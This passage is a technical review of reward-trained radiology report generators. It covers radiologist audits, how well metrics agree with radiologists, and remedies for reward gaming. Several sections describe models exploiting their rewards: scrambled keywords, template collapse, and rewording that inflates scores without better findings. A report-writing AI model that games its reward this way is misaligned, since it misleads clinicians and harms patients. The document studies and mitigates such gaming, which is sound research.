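Few studies have had doctors closely read the output of reward-trained models. In the earliest, by Liu and colleagues in 2019, a single clinician described errors with tubes and lines but didn't report the number of cases or errors. The reward-trained model tended to mention breathing tubes and TieNet tended to mention feeding tubes, but both had trouble identifying chest tubes and some central lines. Yet the model trained with both rewards had its highest precision, 0.880, on the "support devices" label, which is possible because the label doesn't distinguish between devices.

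Hein and colleagues selected three cases and asked one board-certified radiologist to mark up 18 reports, six per case. The six came from two models, each before tuning, after tuning on GREEN, and after tuning on BERTScore. The radiologist saw both the X-ray and the reference report, and coloured correct statements green and incorrect ones red, with other colours for comparisons and measurements that nobody could verify.

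The results favoured tuning on GREEN. In one case, the original CheXagent-2 wrongly described most of the lungs as clear and missed small effusions on both sides. Both tuned versions corrected these errors. In the most complicated case, the version tuned on GREEN had no direct errors.

However, the colours mark only words in the report, so they don't show omissions. In the same complicated case, the reference report mentions wires in the breastbone and surgical clips from an earlier operation. The original CheXagent-2 reported both, but neither tuned version did. Both tuned versions did report the patient's breathing tube and pacemaker, so a label score would still have counted support devices as correct. This is only one case, though, so it can't establish a trend.

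The UniRG-CXR evaluation is the largest of these. About a quarter of the reward in the model's first stage of reinforcement learning came from the similarity between CheXbert's labels for the generated and reference reports. The rest came from RadGraph F1 and BERTScore, and a second stage added a language model's count of errors. Liu, Zhang and colleagues had four radiologists, two in the United States and one each in Canada and India, assess reports from four systems on X-rays from Stanford. The radiologists saw the current and previous X-rays, the available clinical context, and the generated text, which was presented as a draft. They counted an omission when the draft left out an important finding that was evident in the image, so the count didn't depend on what the original radiologist had written.

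The table gives the average number of errors per report. The first column comes from a different, private dataset of 11,815 studies.

| System | Inverse RadCliQ | Overall rating (1 to 5) | All errors | Significant false findings | Significant omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma | 0.92 | 3.41 | 3.33 | 0.533 | 1.283 |
| MedVersa | 0.89 | 3.56 | 3.11 | 0.433 | 1.183 |
| GPT-5 | 0.71 | 3.77 | 2.58 | 0.492 | 0.975 |
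| UniRG-CXR | 1.11 | 3.92 | 2.49 | 0.292 | 0.875 |

UniRG-CXR came first by every measure, so the gain from its training was not just an artefact of the scores. But its lead over GPT-5, which was 56% on RadCliQ, was only 0.09 errors per report by the radiologists' count. GPT-5 came last of the four models on RadCliQ but second with the radiologists. The difference in datasets may explain some of this, but GPT-5 also came last of the four on IU-Xray, probably because a general-purpose model doesn't phrase its reports as radiologists do.

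All four systems made more significant omissions than significant false findings. UniRG-CXR had three omissions for every false finding, compared with two for GPT-5. UniRG-CXR's report on a man with suspected aspiration listed only a small right effusion and an opacity in the right lung. The radiologist's list of omissions included a left effusion, an enlarged heart, congestion, a feeding tube and signs of earlier heart surgery. A reward that favours caution could produce this pattern, but nobody read the model's reports from before reinforcement learning, so the omissions may predate it.

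The paper doesn't state how many cases the radiologists read. To three decimal places, all eight averages for significant errors equal a whole number divided by 120, which would fit 30 cases read by all four radiologists. If so, UniRG-CXR had 105 significant omissions and GPT-5 had 117, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The difference in false findings, 35 for UniRG-CXR and 59 for GPT-5, is less likely to be due to chance.

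The radiologists agreed only moderately with each other. The average correlation between two radiologists' ratings was 0.54, with 0.52 for factual accuracy and 0.56 for completeness.

### How well automatic scores agree with radiologists

Researchers usually validate a metric on ReXVal, the set of 200 report pairs on which GREEN's correlation with radiologists was 0.63. In *ReEvalMed*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) examined how well ReXVal's six radiologists agreed. Depending on which metric had selected the reports, the average correlation between two radiologists' counts was 0.41 to 0.45 for significant omissions and 0.21 to 0.30 for insignificant ones. Li and colleagues conclude that a high correlation with these counts isn't enough to show that a metric is clinically reliable.

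That conclusion is right, but low agreement between individuals is only part of the reason. Averaging over readers cancels much of their random disagreement. If two readers correlate at $r$, the reliability of an average over $k$ readers is

$$\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r},$$

which is 0.82 for six readers and $r=0.43$. Averaging can't correct what all six lacked, though. They compared one text with another, so they could not mark a finding as missing if the reference report had left it out too.

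Li and colleagues propose testing metrics on rewritten reports instead. They made both clinically significant and insignificant changes to 70 real reports. Moving rib fractures from the left side to the right is a significant error, while replacing "no pleural effusion" with "no definite pleural effusion" is not. A good metric's score should drop sharply for the first change, barely move for the second, and fall steadily as the errors get worse. The metrics they tested often failed to separate significant errors from trivial ones and penalised harmless rewording too much.

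Newer metrics agree better with radiologists. RadMatch agreed with the experts on ReXVal as closely as they agreed with one another, and when radiologists audited its decisions on 60 studies, they confirmed 98.5% of its matches and 93.6% of the errors it counted. Unlike a label score, it can count a missing negative finding as a serious error, for example when a scan is ordered to rule out a blood clot in the lungs and the report never mentions one. *Image-aware Evaluation of Generated Medical Reports* (2024) adds the image to the comparison of the two reports and finds that this also improves agreement on ReXVal. *ReportQA* (2026) reports better agreement for its question-based score on 100 pairs of reports, in which one older model wrote all the generated reports.

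These results may not hold for a model trained on the metric, since ReXVal's candidates are reports that were retrieved using a metric. A better validation set would include reports from several stages of reinforcement learning on the metric. If the metric's agreement with radiologists fell from stage to stage, the decline would directly measure the Goodhart effect.

Wording alone can raise a score substantially. In *Closing the Perception-Report Gap*, the researchers held the CT model's decisions about findings fixed and changed how the report opened. GREEN rose from 0.469 to 0.517, while macro F1 over the report's labels rose by only 0.0012 on a corrected version of the data. A radiologist checking which diseases the model had found would have seen almost no improvement.

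### How many cases an audit needs

Suppose radiologists check 60 X-rays that show a fracture and find that the model reported every one. If the model's true omission rate is $r$, the chance of seeing no omission in $n$ suitable cases is

$$(1-r)^n .$$

At $r=5\%$ and $n=60$ this is 4.6%, so a model that misses one fracture in 20 would still pass about one audit in 22. Finding zero omissions in $n$ cases rules out rates above roughly $3/n$ with 95% confidence, so ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 cases.

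All 60 cases must contain the finding, so a random sample of 60 X-rays won't work. In Liu and colleagues' MIMIC-CXR test set, 3.8% of cases were positive for fracture. A random sample of 60 would contain two or three fracture cases on average, and about one sample in ten would contain none. If a sample has two and the model reports both, the true omission rate could still be as high as 78%. Collecting 60 fracture cases at random would take nearly 1,600 X-rays.

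Auditors should therefore choose cases by the findings they contain. A labeler can help search the original reports for fractures, but finding scoliosis or an old collarbone injury requires a text search. Neither method finds what the original radiologist left out. The set should also include normal X-rays, to reveal false alarms and to keep readers from expecting a fracture every time. Such a set has a far higher share of fractures than a hospital's usual patients, so its overall error rate doesn't apply to those patients without reweighting.

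Measuring a change takes more cases than ruling out a high rate. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in omissions from 10% to 20%, an audit needs about 200 suitable X-rays for each version of the model if the two versions get different images. If both versions get the same images, about 80 can be enough, as long as nearly all the changes are new omissions. The audits described above include far fewer suitable X-rays than this for any single rare finding.

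Radiologists also miss errors. For their CT benchmark, Corbière and colleagues had a language model plant up to seven errors in each of 300 rewritten reports. Two radiologists compared each report with the reference report without knowing what had been planted. The number of errors they logged averaged between 70% and 84% of the number planted, and some of the logged errors may not have been planted ones. They rated only 29% of the logged errors as significant, although every planted error was intended to be significant.

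If readers catch only 70% of omissions, an audit of 60 cases that finds none rules out omission rates above about 7% instead of 5%. Choosing cases by finding also reduces this problem, because once a radiologist has confirmed that an X-ray shows a fracture, the reader only has to check whether the report mentions it.

### Reading the image before the draft

A false statement in a draft gives the radiologist something to check. If the draft mentions an effusion, the radiologist looks for it at the base of the lung. When the draft omits a fracture, the radiologist has to notice it unprompted, while the text directs attention elsewhere. A fluent draft with the usual headings can also seem complete despite the omission.

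The eye-tracking study *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (2025) found that inexperienced readers relied more on the visual guidance of a structured template, and warns that this may encourage them to depend on it too much. The study supports the concern only indirectly, because a template is not a finished draft.

The UniRG-CXR readers saw the generated text as a draft while they judged the image. They still recorded more omissions than false findings, so readers can notice omissions with a draft in front of them. But they may have missed some, so their counts are better treated as a minimum. Showing readers the reference report, as Hein and colleagues did, helps them notice what the draft left out, but only if the original radiologist mentioned it.

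Blind reading avoids both problems. The radiologist first lists the findings from the X-ray and the clinical question, without seeing any report. Someone then compares that list with the generated text and marks each finding as reported, missing or wrong. A second radiologist should list the findings independently, since one reader will overlook things too, and a third can settle disagreements. When readers compare several reports side by side, the auditors should also hide which model wrote each one and shuffle their positions, as the review tool in *BTReport* (2026) does for brain tumour reports.

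Reading an image blind takes more of a radiologist's time than correcting a draft. But the list of findings doesn't depend on any model, so researchers can use it to grade the supervised model, every saved version from reinforcement learning, and later models trained on a different reward. The 300 blind readings could show when in training the fractures began to disappear from the reports.

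## Changing the reward and the training to reduce gaming

Every automatic score leaves some way to earn reward without describing the image better. A remedy is still worthwhile if the remaining exploit is hard to learn or does little harm. Remedies can change the score or how the model learns from it. One design for chest CT uses no reward and relies on a separate detector to determine the findings.

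### Mixing several scores

Many developers add scores together, hoping that text which fools one score will do badly on another. If an exploit raises one score by $g$ and lowers another by $l$, it still pays whenever

$$w_1\,g > w_2\,l,$$

where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the weights of the two scores. In *REVA-PO*'s example, the scrambled keywords gain 0.250 in RadGraph F1 over the readable report and lose only 0.138 in BLEU. An unweighted sum therefore still prefers the scrambled text, and BLEU would need more than 1.8 times the weight of RadGraph F1 to reverse that. Mixing makes an exploit less profitable without necessarily removing it. It gives no protection at all against a weakness that every component shares, such as treating the reference report as complete.

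Liu, Zhang and colleagues took the weights for UniRG-CXR from RadCliQ, a composite score that agrees with radiologists better than its individual parts do. The reward in their first stage of reinforcement learning was

$$R = 0.370\,\text{BERTScore}+0.253\,\text{SembScore}+0.377\,\text{RadGraph F1},$$

where SembScore is the similarity between CheXbert's labels for the two reports. About three quarters of the weight goes to BERTScore and RadGraph F1, which both depend on wording. A report that loses 0.20 on SembScore can recover the loss by gaining 0.14 on BERTScore.

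Gundersen and colleagues got good results from RadCliQ as a reward, but a test by Liu, Zhang and colleagues suggests a limit. When they trained without a term for clinical errors, the number of errors that a language model counted per report fluctuated without steadily improving. They therefore added a second stage that includes

$$0.5\times\frac{1}{\text{errors}+1},$$

and the error count then fell steadily. In the finished model, 21.3% of reports had at most one counted error, compared with 16.1% for MedVersa. The same error counter supplied the reward, though, so the radiologists' error counts are better evidence.

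With this term, the incentive to correct an error is also weakest in the reports with the most errors. Correcting the only error in a report adds 0.25 to the reward, but correcting one of five adds only 0.017. If the other weights stay unchanged, rewording that raises RadGraph F1 by 0.044 adds the same 0.017. A fixed penalty per error would reward every correction equally.

**Equal weights don't give the scores equal influence.** Zhang and colleagues add RadGraph F1, CheXbert micro F1 and RaTEScore without weights. GRPO learns from differences between reports for the same image, so the score that varies most among them has the most influence. *REVA-PO* found that CheXpert F1 varied widely among the reports sampled for one image, while RadGraph F1 was fairly stable. If CheXbert F1 behaves similarly, it probably dominates the sum.

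The results on MIMIC-CXR fit this explanation. Compared with supervised fine-tuning alone, EditGRPO raised CheXbert micro F1 by 0.045 and RaTEScore by 0.028, but RadGraph F1 fell by 0.010 even though it was part of the reward. Zhang and colleagues attribute the weak RadGraph result to the metric's sensitivity to exact wording, and the increase in GREEN supports their interpretation. On ReXGradient, another large chest X-ray dataset, the sum of the three scores was 0.011 lower after EditGRPO than after supervised fine-tuning, while GREEN was 0.033 higher, so a composite reward can understate an improvement as well as overstate one.

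Huang and colleagues handle unequal variation among their four rewards by standardising each one within the group before averaging them. Suppose a group of two reports scores 0.67 and 1.00 on CheXbert F1, and 0.30 and 0.20 on RadGraph F1. The second report's plain sum is 0.23 higher, but after standardising, the two differences cancel. The drawback is that a trivial difference can count as much as a large one. The differences would still cancel if the RadGraph F1 scores were 0.201 and 0.200.

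Their results are among the best evidence for a mixed reward that includes label F1, because they compare the model before and after reinforcement learning on scores outside the reward:

| Score on MIMIC-CXR | In the reward? | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXbert micro F1 | Yes | 0.550 | 0.603 |
| RadGraph F1 | Yes | 0.236 | 0.271 |
| GREEN | No | 0.320 | 0.360 |
| SRR-BERT F1 | No | 0.501 | 0.515 |

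Part of the gain in GREEN made up for an earlier loss. A version that wrote the report without reasoning first had scored 0.335 after supervised fine-tuning.

The final model, ARIVE, also beat the much larger general-purpose model Qwen3.5 on every automatic measure of clinical content. But a radiologist who did not know which model had written each report rated the two models' reports about equally, at 3.47 and 3.51 out of 5. A language model found 216 observations in Qwen3.5's reports that were not in the reference reports, and only 66 in ARIVE's. Huang and colleagues suggest that the radiologist may have accepted some of the extra observations after looking at the image. If so, the automatic scores penalised Qwen3.5 for correct findings, and mixing in more scores based on the same references would not fix this.

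### Adding corrected reports during training

Changing the score doesn't help if every report sampled for an image omits the same finding. To address this, Zhang and colleagues have the model write half of the reports for each image, and a program fills the other half with corrected copies of the model's reports.

The program compares the clinical entities in the generated and reference reports. If one report asserts something the other denies, the program replaces the generated sentence with the reference sentence. If there is no conflict, it replaces or deletes a sentence with an unsupported finding. If there are no unsupported findings either, it appends a reference sentence that contains a missing finding.

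Suppose the model writes the same normal template four times for a patient with an effusion. Ordinary GRPO gets no training signal from that group because all four reports receive the same reward. EditGRPO adds four copies edited to mention the effusion. If the templates score 0 and the edited copies score 1, the copies have an advantage of +0.5 and the templates −0.5, since EditGRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Training then pushes the model away from the template, even if it would never have mentioned the effusion on its own.

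The new sentence comes from a radiologist who may have known things that the images don't show. If the model can't detect the effusion, this training teaches it to guess. The program also extracts entities with a tool from the work that introduced RaTEScore. RaTEScore is part of the reward, so the edits and the reward may share some errors.

### Rewarding location and reasoning

*Enhancing Visual Reasoning in Chest X-Ray Report Generation Using Reinforcement Learning*, from September 2026, tries to make the model look before it writes. The model first lists anatomical regions, giving a box and a short description of the findings for each, and then writes the report. The reward has several steps:

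1. A program checks the format. Output in the wrong format earns nothing, and correct formatting earns no reward of its own, because an easy reward for format had overshadowed the others.
2. The program compares each box with the annotated box for that region. It divides the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover, a ratio called intersection over union (IoU). The location reward is the average over all annotated regions.
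3. If a region's IoU exceeds 0.25, the model also earns the RadGraph F1 of its description of that region.

When the reward depended only on location, the model placed the boxes correctly but repeated the same findings for different regions, because the text no longer affected the reward. When the reward depended only on the facts, the model could describe a named region correctly but draw the box somewhere else. The table gives the scores on validation images after training on a quarter of the data.

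| Rewards | RadGraph F1 | BLEU-4 | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 21.18 | 5.36 | 55.22 |
| Location only | 20.68 | 6.63 | 52.30 |
| Facts only | 20.27 | 4.69 | 54.27 |
| Both, IoU above 0.25 | 23.73 | 7.89 | 55.25 |
| Both, IoU above 0.50 | 20.21 | 4.98 | 54.74 |

Only the combination with the lower threshold scored higher on RadGraph F1 than the version with neither reward. The paper suggests that too few descriptions earned a reward early in training with the higher threshold.

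These results need some caution. The facts-only row matches the row for a combined reward with a threshold of zero on all five reported measures. Under the paper's formula, that combined reward should still reward location, so the two rows should come from different training runs. At least one is probably mislabeled, which weakens the claim that rewarding facts alone did worse than rewarding neither facts nor location. RadGraph F1 is also part of the reward, and BERTScore, which isn't, barely differed between the combined reward and no reward.

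The location test is lenient too. A box of the right size can be shifted sideways by nearly 60% of its width and still have an IoU above 0.25. The boxes mark anatomical regions instead of disease, and the heart is in roughly the same place in most frontal X-rays, so a model could probably pass many of these tests by predicting the average box for each region.

In the same paper, rewarding the reasoning worked best when the report was rewarded too. RadGraph F1 was 21.0 with a reward for only the report, 23.2 with a reward for only the reasoning, and 27.9 with both. The model rewarded only for its reasoning tended to list left and right effusions separately, where a radiologist would write "bilateral".

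Huang and colleagues found that better localisation doesn't guarantee better reports. They trained a version of their model without the CheXbert reward for the final report and tested it on 142 abnormal X-rays with hand-annotated regions. Average IoU rose from 0.474 to 0.493, but the report's CheXbert micro F1 fell from 0.505 to 0.463.

Written reasoning may still help a reader check the report. A radiologist reviewed 100 of ARIVE's reports and found errors in 8. Two weeks later, with the model's reasoning available, the same radiologist found errors in 11, and the median review time rose from 24.5 to 42.5 seconds. The radiologist might have found some of those errors on a second look anyway. Reasoning can also agree with a false report. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, the model's reasoning describes a mildly enlarged heart and the report repeats this, although the reference report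 doesn't mention it.

### Extra weight for rare findings

Huang and colleagues weight each CheXbert label by one over the square root of its frequency. If effusion is ten times as common as fracture, fracture gets about 3.2 times the weight. Consider a patient with both. A report that mentions only the effusion has an ordinary F1 of 0.67, but its weighted F1 is about

$$\frac{2}{2+3.2}=0.38,$$

so leaving out the fracture costs nearly twice as much. But if the patient has only an effusion, wrongly adding a fracture also lowers the weighted F1 to 0.38, so the weights don't generally favour reporting more fractures.

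The measured benefit of the weights is small. Removing them lowered macro F1 from 0.408 to 0.400 on the full test set of abnormal studies and from 0.444 to 0.400 on the 142 annotated cases. The full test set is the better guide because a few cases can greatly change a rare label's F1 in a sample of 142. Removing any one of the four rewards instead of the weights also lowered macro F1 on the 142 cases to 0.400 or below.

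Weights have no effect when every sampled report treats the fracture the same way. In Vosoughi and colleagues' training, rewards for fracture were equal in nearly every group, and multiplying a difference of zero by 3.2 still gives zero. Sampling more reports or adding edited ones would address this more directly.

### A setting for precision and recall

The 2026 model by Chen, Jin and colleagues lets the user choose how cautious its reports are by setting $\lambda$, the weight of precision against recall in its clinical reward. This weighting affects the threshold for reporting a finding.

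Let $P$ be the current precision over a large test set, and suppose the model asserts as many findings as the references contain. Adding a finding with probability $q$ changes precision in proportion to $q-P$ and recall in proportion to $q$. The addition raises the reward when

$$\lambda(q-P)+(1-\lambda)q>0,\quad\text{that is,}\quad q>\lambda P.$$

At a precision of 0.5, the threshold is 15% for $\lambda=0.3$ and 40% for $\lambda=0.8$. At $\lambda=0.5$, the threshold is half of F1, as it should be, because precision, recall and F1 are equal under this assumption.

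Setting $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 avoids two easy ways to game the reward. With $\lambda=0$, a model does best by asserting every finding for every patient, and with $\lambda=1$, by asserting only the finding it rates most probable.

A single setting still applies to all 14 labels, but a doctor may want a report to mention even a slight suspicion of pneumothorax and to mention an enlarged heart only when it is clear. Separate values for each label would solve this problem, but they still couldn't make up for findings the labeler doesn't cover.

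### When the reference doesn't mention a finding

When the reference report doesn't mention a finding, most label rewards treat the finding as absent. In August 2026, Kobayashi and colleagues proposed treating it as unknown. Their method, PU-DPO, adapts positive-unlabeled learning, which trains a classifier on confirmed positive cases and unlabeled cases, which may be positive or negative.

For each X-ray, a language model edits a generated report into two versions that differ in one finding. For example, only one version might mention a small left effusion. Ordinary Direct Preference Optimization would train the report generator to prefer the version that matches the radiologist's report. If the radiologist left out a visible effusion, the generator would learn to leave it out too.

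Suppose 300 of 1,000 patients have an effusion and their reports mention 200 of them. Ordinary training treats the other 800 patients as healthy, although 100 of them are not. PU-DPO estimates the loss for the 700 healthy patients without knowing who they are. It calculates the loss as if leaving out the effusion were right for all 1,000, then subtracts the share that belongs to the 300 patients with an effusion. The 200 reported cases stand in for all 300. The full loss is

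$$L=\alpha L^{+}_{\text{pos}}+\left(L^{-}_{\text{all}}-\alpha L^{-}_{\text{pos}}\right).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the true share of patients with the finding, 0.3 in this example. $L^{+}$ is the average loss when mentioning the finding is the right answer, and $L^{-}$ is the average loss when omitting it is the right answer. The subscripts show whether the average covers the reported positive cases or all patients.

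The method needs an estimate of $\alpha$ because the number of cases the reports omit is unknown. If a developer sets it to 0.2, the share that the reports mention, the formula reduces to ordinary training. Setting it to 0.4 subtracts too much and pushes the model to report effusions in healthy patients. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore consider a low estimate safer, though it may reduce the benefit.

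In a controlled test, the researchers took X-rays with confirmed labels and deleted 10%, 20% or 30% of the positive mentions from the training reports. The recall of ordinary preference training fell as the deletions increased, while PU-DPO kept a recall of 0.76 to 0.77 with 30% deleted, at similar specificity. The test favoured PU-DPO because the deletions were random and the researchers gave it the true value of $\alpha$.

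In real reports, radiologists may not omit findings at random. On 500 X-rays labeled by five radiologists, PU-DPO recovered more of the omitted findings overall than ordinary preference training did, but not more of the enlarged hearts. A statistical test showed that the reported and omitted cases of enlarged hearts looked different. One possible reason is that radiologists more often leave out mild enlargement, especially in intensive care, where the doctor may only want to know whether a tube is in the right place. If so, the reported cases are mostly clear enlargement and don't represent the omitted ones well.

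Kobayashi and colleagues say that their sample was too small to show a consistent improvement on every measure. Some models also raised more false alarms after training. The real-data experiments covered only seven subtypes of three findings. PU-DPO also assumes that the labeler never marks an absent finding as positive, but the method does correct a fault that a held-out labeler can't detect.

### Rewarding text overlap instead of labels

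*REVA-PO* uses BLEU-4, an older kind of reward that compares sequences of up to four words with the reference. Training on CheXpert F1 had collapsed, and training on RadGraph F1 had brought only a small gain. The table shows the effects of the reward and of the two changes to the training method explained in the next part.

| Training | BLEU-4 | CheXpert precision | CheXpert recall | CheXpert F1 |
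|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.118 | 0.526 | 0.431 | 0.474 |
| RadGraph F1 reward | 0.123 | 0.529 | 0.440 | 0.480 |
| BLEU-4 reward | 0.143 | 0.569 | 0.455 | 0.506 |
| BLEU-4, constant drift penalty | 0.138 | 0.528 | 0.448 | 0.484 |
| BLEU-4, no resets | 0.134 | 0.530 | 0.439 | 0.481 |
| BLEU-4, no drift penalty | 0.132 | 0.522 | 0.416 | 0.463 |

CheXpert F1 was not part of the reward or of the score used to choose the best version, so this is a real held-out gain. Precision and recall both rose, and a threshold change alone would not normally raise both.

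This seems to contradict the 2019 warning by Liu, Hsu and colleagues that text overlap rewards false statements in familiar words. But their own model trained on text overlap also had a higher micro F1 than the one trained on labels, although it raised more false alarms. Both results make sense if radiologists' phrases usually state the right findings but rewarding overlap does little to prevent errors when they don't.

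The reward can still favor a report that names the wrong side. Suppose the reference reads "there is a small left pleural effusion". Replacing "left" with "right" keeps one of its four runs of four words. The correct paraphrase "a small effusion is present on the left" keeps none, so it scores lower. CheXpert wouldn't reveal the mistake because it gives effusions on either side the same label.

*REVA-PO* supports its choice by measuring how often BLEU-4 and CheXpert F1 agree on the best of four sampled reports. They agreed for 61.9% of images before reinforcement learning, well above the 25% expected by chance, and for 78.2% afterwards. The increase is harder to interpret, because training may also have made the four reports more alike. If all four are identical, they tie on both metrics, and standard software then picks the first report for both, which counts as agreement.

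The model's prompt lists the findings predicted by a separate classifier trained on CheXpert's labels. Other systems might not have this help. Training with BLEU-4 may have taught the model to describe these findings in radiologists' words more than to read the X-ray better. Giving the trained model a wrong list would show how much it relies on the classifier.

The collapse under CheXpert F1 doesn't show that label rewards fail in general. Lee and colleagues trained on CheXbert F1 without reporting a collapse. *REVA-PO* sampled only four reports per image, so its estimates of which reports were better than average may have been too noisy for such a variable reward.

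In *SDR*, Gulluk and colleagues use the distance between sentence vectors as a reward. This is a middle ground between word overlap and labels, since neither exact wording nor sentence order has to match. The comparison needs to run in both directions. If the reward depended only on whether each generated sentence had a close match in the reference, a report with a single correct sentence would earn full marks. Also matching each reference sentence against the generated report penalises omissions. Even then, the reward depends on whether the vectors separate clinically different sentences. In Nicolson and colleagues' example, a vector-based reward still gave 0.92 to a sentence that named the wrong lobe.

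### Limiting drift and resetting the model

The usual KL penalty has the same strength for every report. *REVA-PO* varies it according to the report's reward and how uncertain the reference model, a frozen earlier version of the model, was about the report's words. Let $h$ be that uncertainty, scaled from 0 for the least uncertain report in the group to 1 for the most. On MIMIC-CXR the penalty strength is

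$$\beta=\begin{cases}0.10-0.05\,h & \text{if the reward is above the group average,}\\ 0.10+0.02\,h & \text{if it is below.}\end{cases}$$

An unusual report that scores well gets half the normal penalty, and an unusual report that scores badly gets a slightly larger one. This gives the model more freedom to learn a rare finding that it seldom mentions. It also gives the model the same freedom to learn an exploit, since exploits score well and may be unusual too.

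The other change is a periodic reset. After each pass through the training data, a program scores the model on validation images. Every third pass, the program restores the best version so far and makes it the new reference for the KL penalty. Without resets, training collapsed after about 6,000 steps. A common alternative is to update the reference continuously to follow the model, but then the reference also picks up any flaws the model develops.

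The reset protects only against behaviors that lower the validation score, which here is almost entirely text overlap. The score is the sum of the language measures plus a tenth of RadGraph F1. If the language measures are the six that the paper reports, RadGraph F1 makes up less than 2% of the final model's score. Fluent reports with the wrong side or severity could easily score well. Each reset also returns the penalty to zero, so the model can move further from its original version than a single fixed reference would allow. Using a held-out labeler to choose the version for each reset would make the resets a better safeguard.

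In the run without any drift penalty, BLEU-4 rose from 0.118 to 0.132, but CheXpert F1 fell from 0.474 to 0.463. This looks like a mild Goodhart effect, although RadGraph F1 rose from 0.220 to 0.235. Training was also unstable, with the sampled reports' average reward falling towards zero early in the run.

A drift penalty may not always be necessary. Liu, Zhang and colleagues left it out of their first stage, in which they sampled 16 reports per image. They added it, with a strength of 0.03, when they introduced the language model's error count, because they worried about over-optimising that score.

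The way training averages over words can also encourage padding. Ordinary GRPO divides each report's contribution by its length, so each word in a long, bad report gets a smaller correction than a word in a short, bad one. *REVA-PO* avoids this by giving all words in the group of reports equal weight. This removes one incentive to write long reports but doesn't correct a score that rewards repetition, which length-controlled GREEN is meant to do.

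### Separating detection from writing

CLarGen, the chest CT system from *Generating Reports or Repeating Templates?*, has no reward for the writer to exploit. It divides the work between several components:

1. A detector estimates the probability of each of 18 findings from the scan. Its training gives extra weight to rare findings and difficult cases.
2. A search program selects five reports from other patients. It favours reports that resemble the scan and match the detector's findings, and it tries to cover every detected finding at least once.
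3. MedGemma-27B, a medical language model, writes the report from the list of findings, the five examples, and details such as the patient's age and sex. Its weights stay frozen.

A frozen writer can't learn which phrases a labeler prefers, and it can't drift towards a template during training. The results on CT-RATE differ sharply from those of CT-CHAT, which learned to write reports directly from scans:

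| Measure | CT-CHAT | CLarGen |
|---|---|---|
| Macro F1 | 0.189 | 0.486 |
| Precision | 0.493 | 0.405 |
| Recall | 0.164 | 0.646 |
| Recall, rarest quarter of findings | 0.035 | 0.628 |
| BLEU | 0.277 | 0.208 |
| Most common report | 28.9% | 1.8% |

CLarGen's recall was 0.622 for common findings and about the same for rare ones. The tradeoff was that about six in ten of its positive statements were wrong, averaged across labels. A developer can adjust this tradeoff by changing the detector's thresholds, which is much easier than changing how a trained report generator writes.

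The lower BLEU score could plausibly mean that CLarGen relies less on stock phrases about normal findings, as the paper suggests, rather than that its reports are worse. Such phrases raise BLEU because most radiologists' reports consist largely of normal statements. However, the paper's separate ratings of style and accuracy come from a language model, and no radiologist compared the reports.

CLarGen's reports can't be much better than the detector. With the weakest of the three image encoders (the networks that turn a scan into features), a simple classifier reached a macro F1 of 0.385 and CLarGen's reports reached 0.342. With the strongest encoder, the classifier reached 0.512 and the reports reached 0.486. Better image features therefore improve CLarGen's reports, although they barely helped the model trained to write reports directly from them.

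**The writer never receives the scan.** The labels indicate that an effusion is present, but not its side or size. If the report includes such details, they must come from other patients' reports or from the language model's general knowledge, and the label score can't detect that they were invented. The writer also can only copy findings outside the 18 labels from similar patients' reports or leave them out.

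The examples also affect the label score: adding the five reports to the list of findings raised the writer's macro F1 from 0.408 to 0.497, although the detector's decisions hadn't changed. The examples may have supplied phrases that RadBERT labels more accurately, or they may have added correct findings that the detector missed. Checking the extra findings against the scans would distinguish those the scans support from those copied from the examples that matched the labels by chance.

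A more complete design would have the detector pass the side, size and certainty of each finding to the writer, so the writer wouldn't have to invent them. That would require annotations for those details, which the 18 labels don't provide.

### The remedies compared

The results below come from different models and datasets, so their sizes aren't directly comparable.

| Remedy | Fault it addresses | Main evidence | Gap left |
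|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed scores | Exploits of a single score | GREEN, not rewarded, rose from 0.320 to 0.360 (Huang and colleagues) | Faults that all the scores share, such as incomplete references |
| Corrected copies of sampled reports | Groups of near-identical templates | GREEN was 0.383, against 0.358 for supervised fine-tuning alone (Zhang and colleagues) | May teach the model to guess what the image doesn't show |
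| Location and facts together | Findings not tied to the right region | RadGraph F1 was 23.7, against 21.2 with neither reward (*Enhancing Visual Reasoning*) | RadGraph F1 is also the reward, and loosely placed boxes can pass |
| Extra weight for rare findings | Neglect of rare labels | Macro F1 was 0.408 with weights and 0.400 without (Huang and colleagues) | No effect if the sampled reports all treat the finding alike |
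| Precision–recall setting | A reporting threshold that doesn't suit the use | Precision rose and recall fell as the setting increased (Chen, Jin and colleagues) | One setting for all labels |
| Positive-unlabeled preference training | Visible findings missing from references | Recall stayed at 0.76 to 0.77 with 30% of mentions deleted (Kobayashi and colleagues) | Needs a prevalence estimate and works poorly when omissions aren't random |
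| BLEU-4 reward with a variable drift penalty and resets | Unstable training on label scores | CheXpert F1 rose from 0.474 to 0.506 (*REVA-PO*) | False details in familiar wording, which the validation score may also miss |
| Separate detector and frozen writer | Templates and missed findings | Macro F1 was 0.486, against 0.189 for CT-CHAT (*Generating Reports or Repeating Templates?*) | Detector errors, and details that don't come from the scan |
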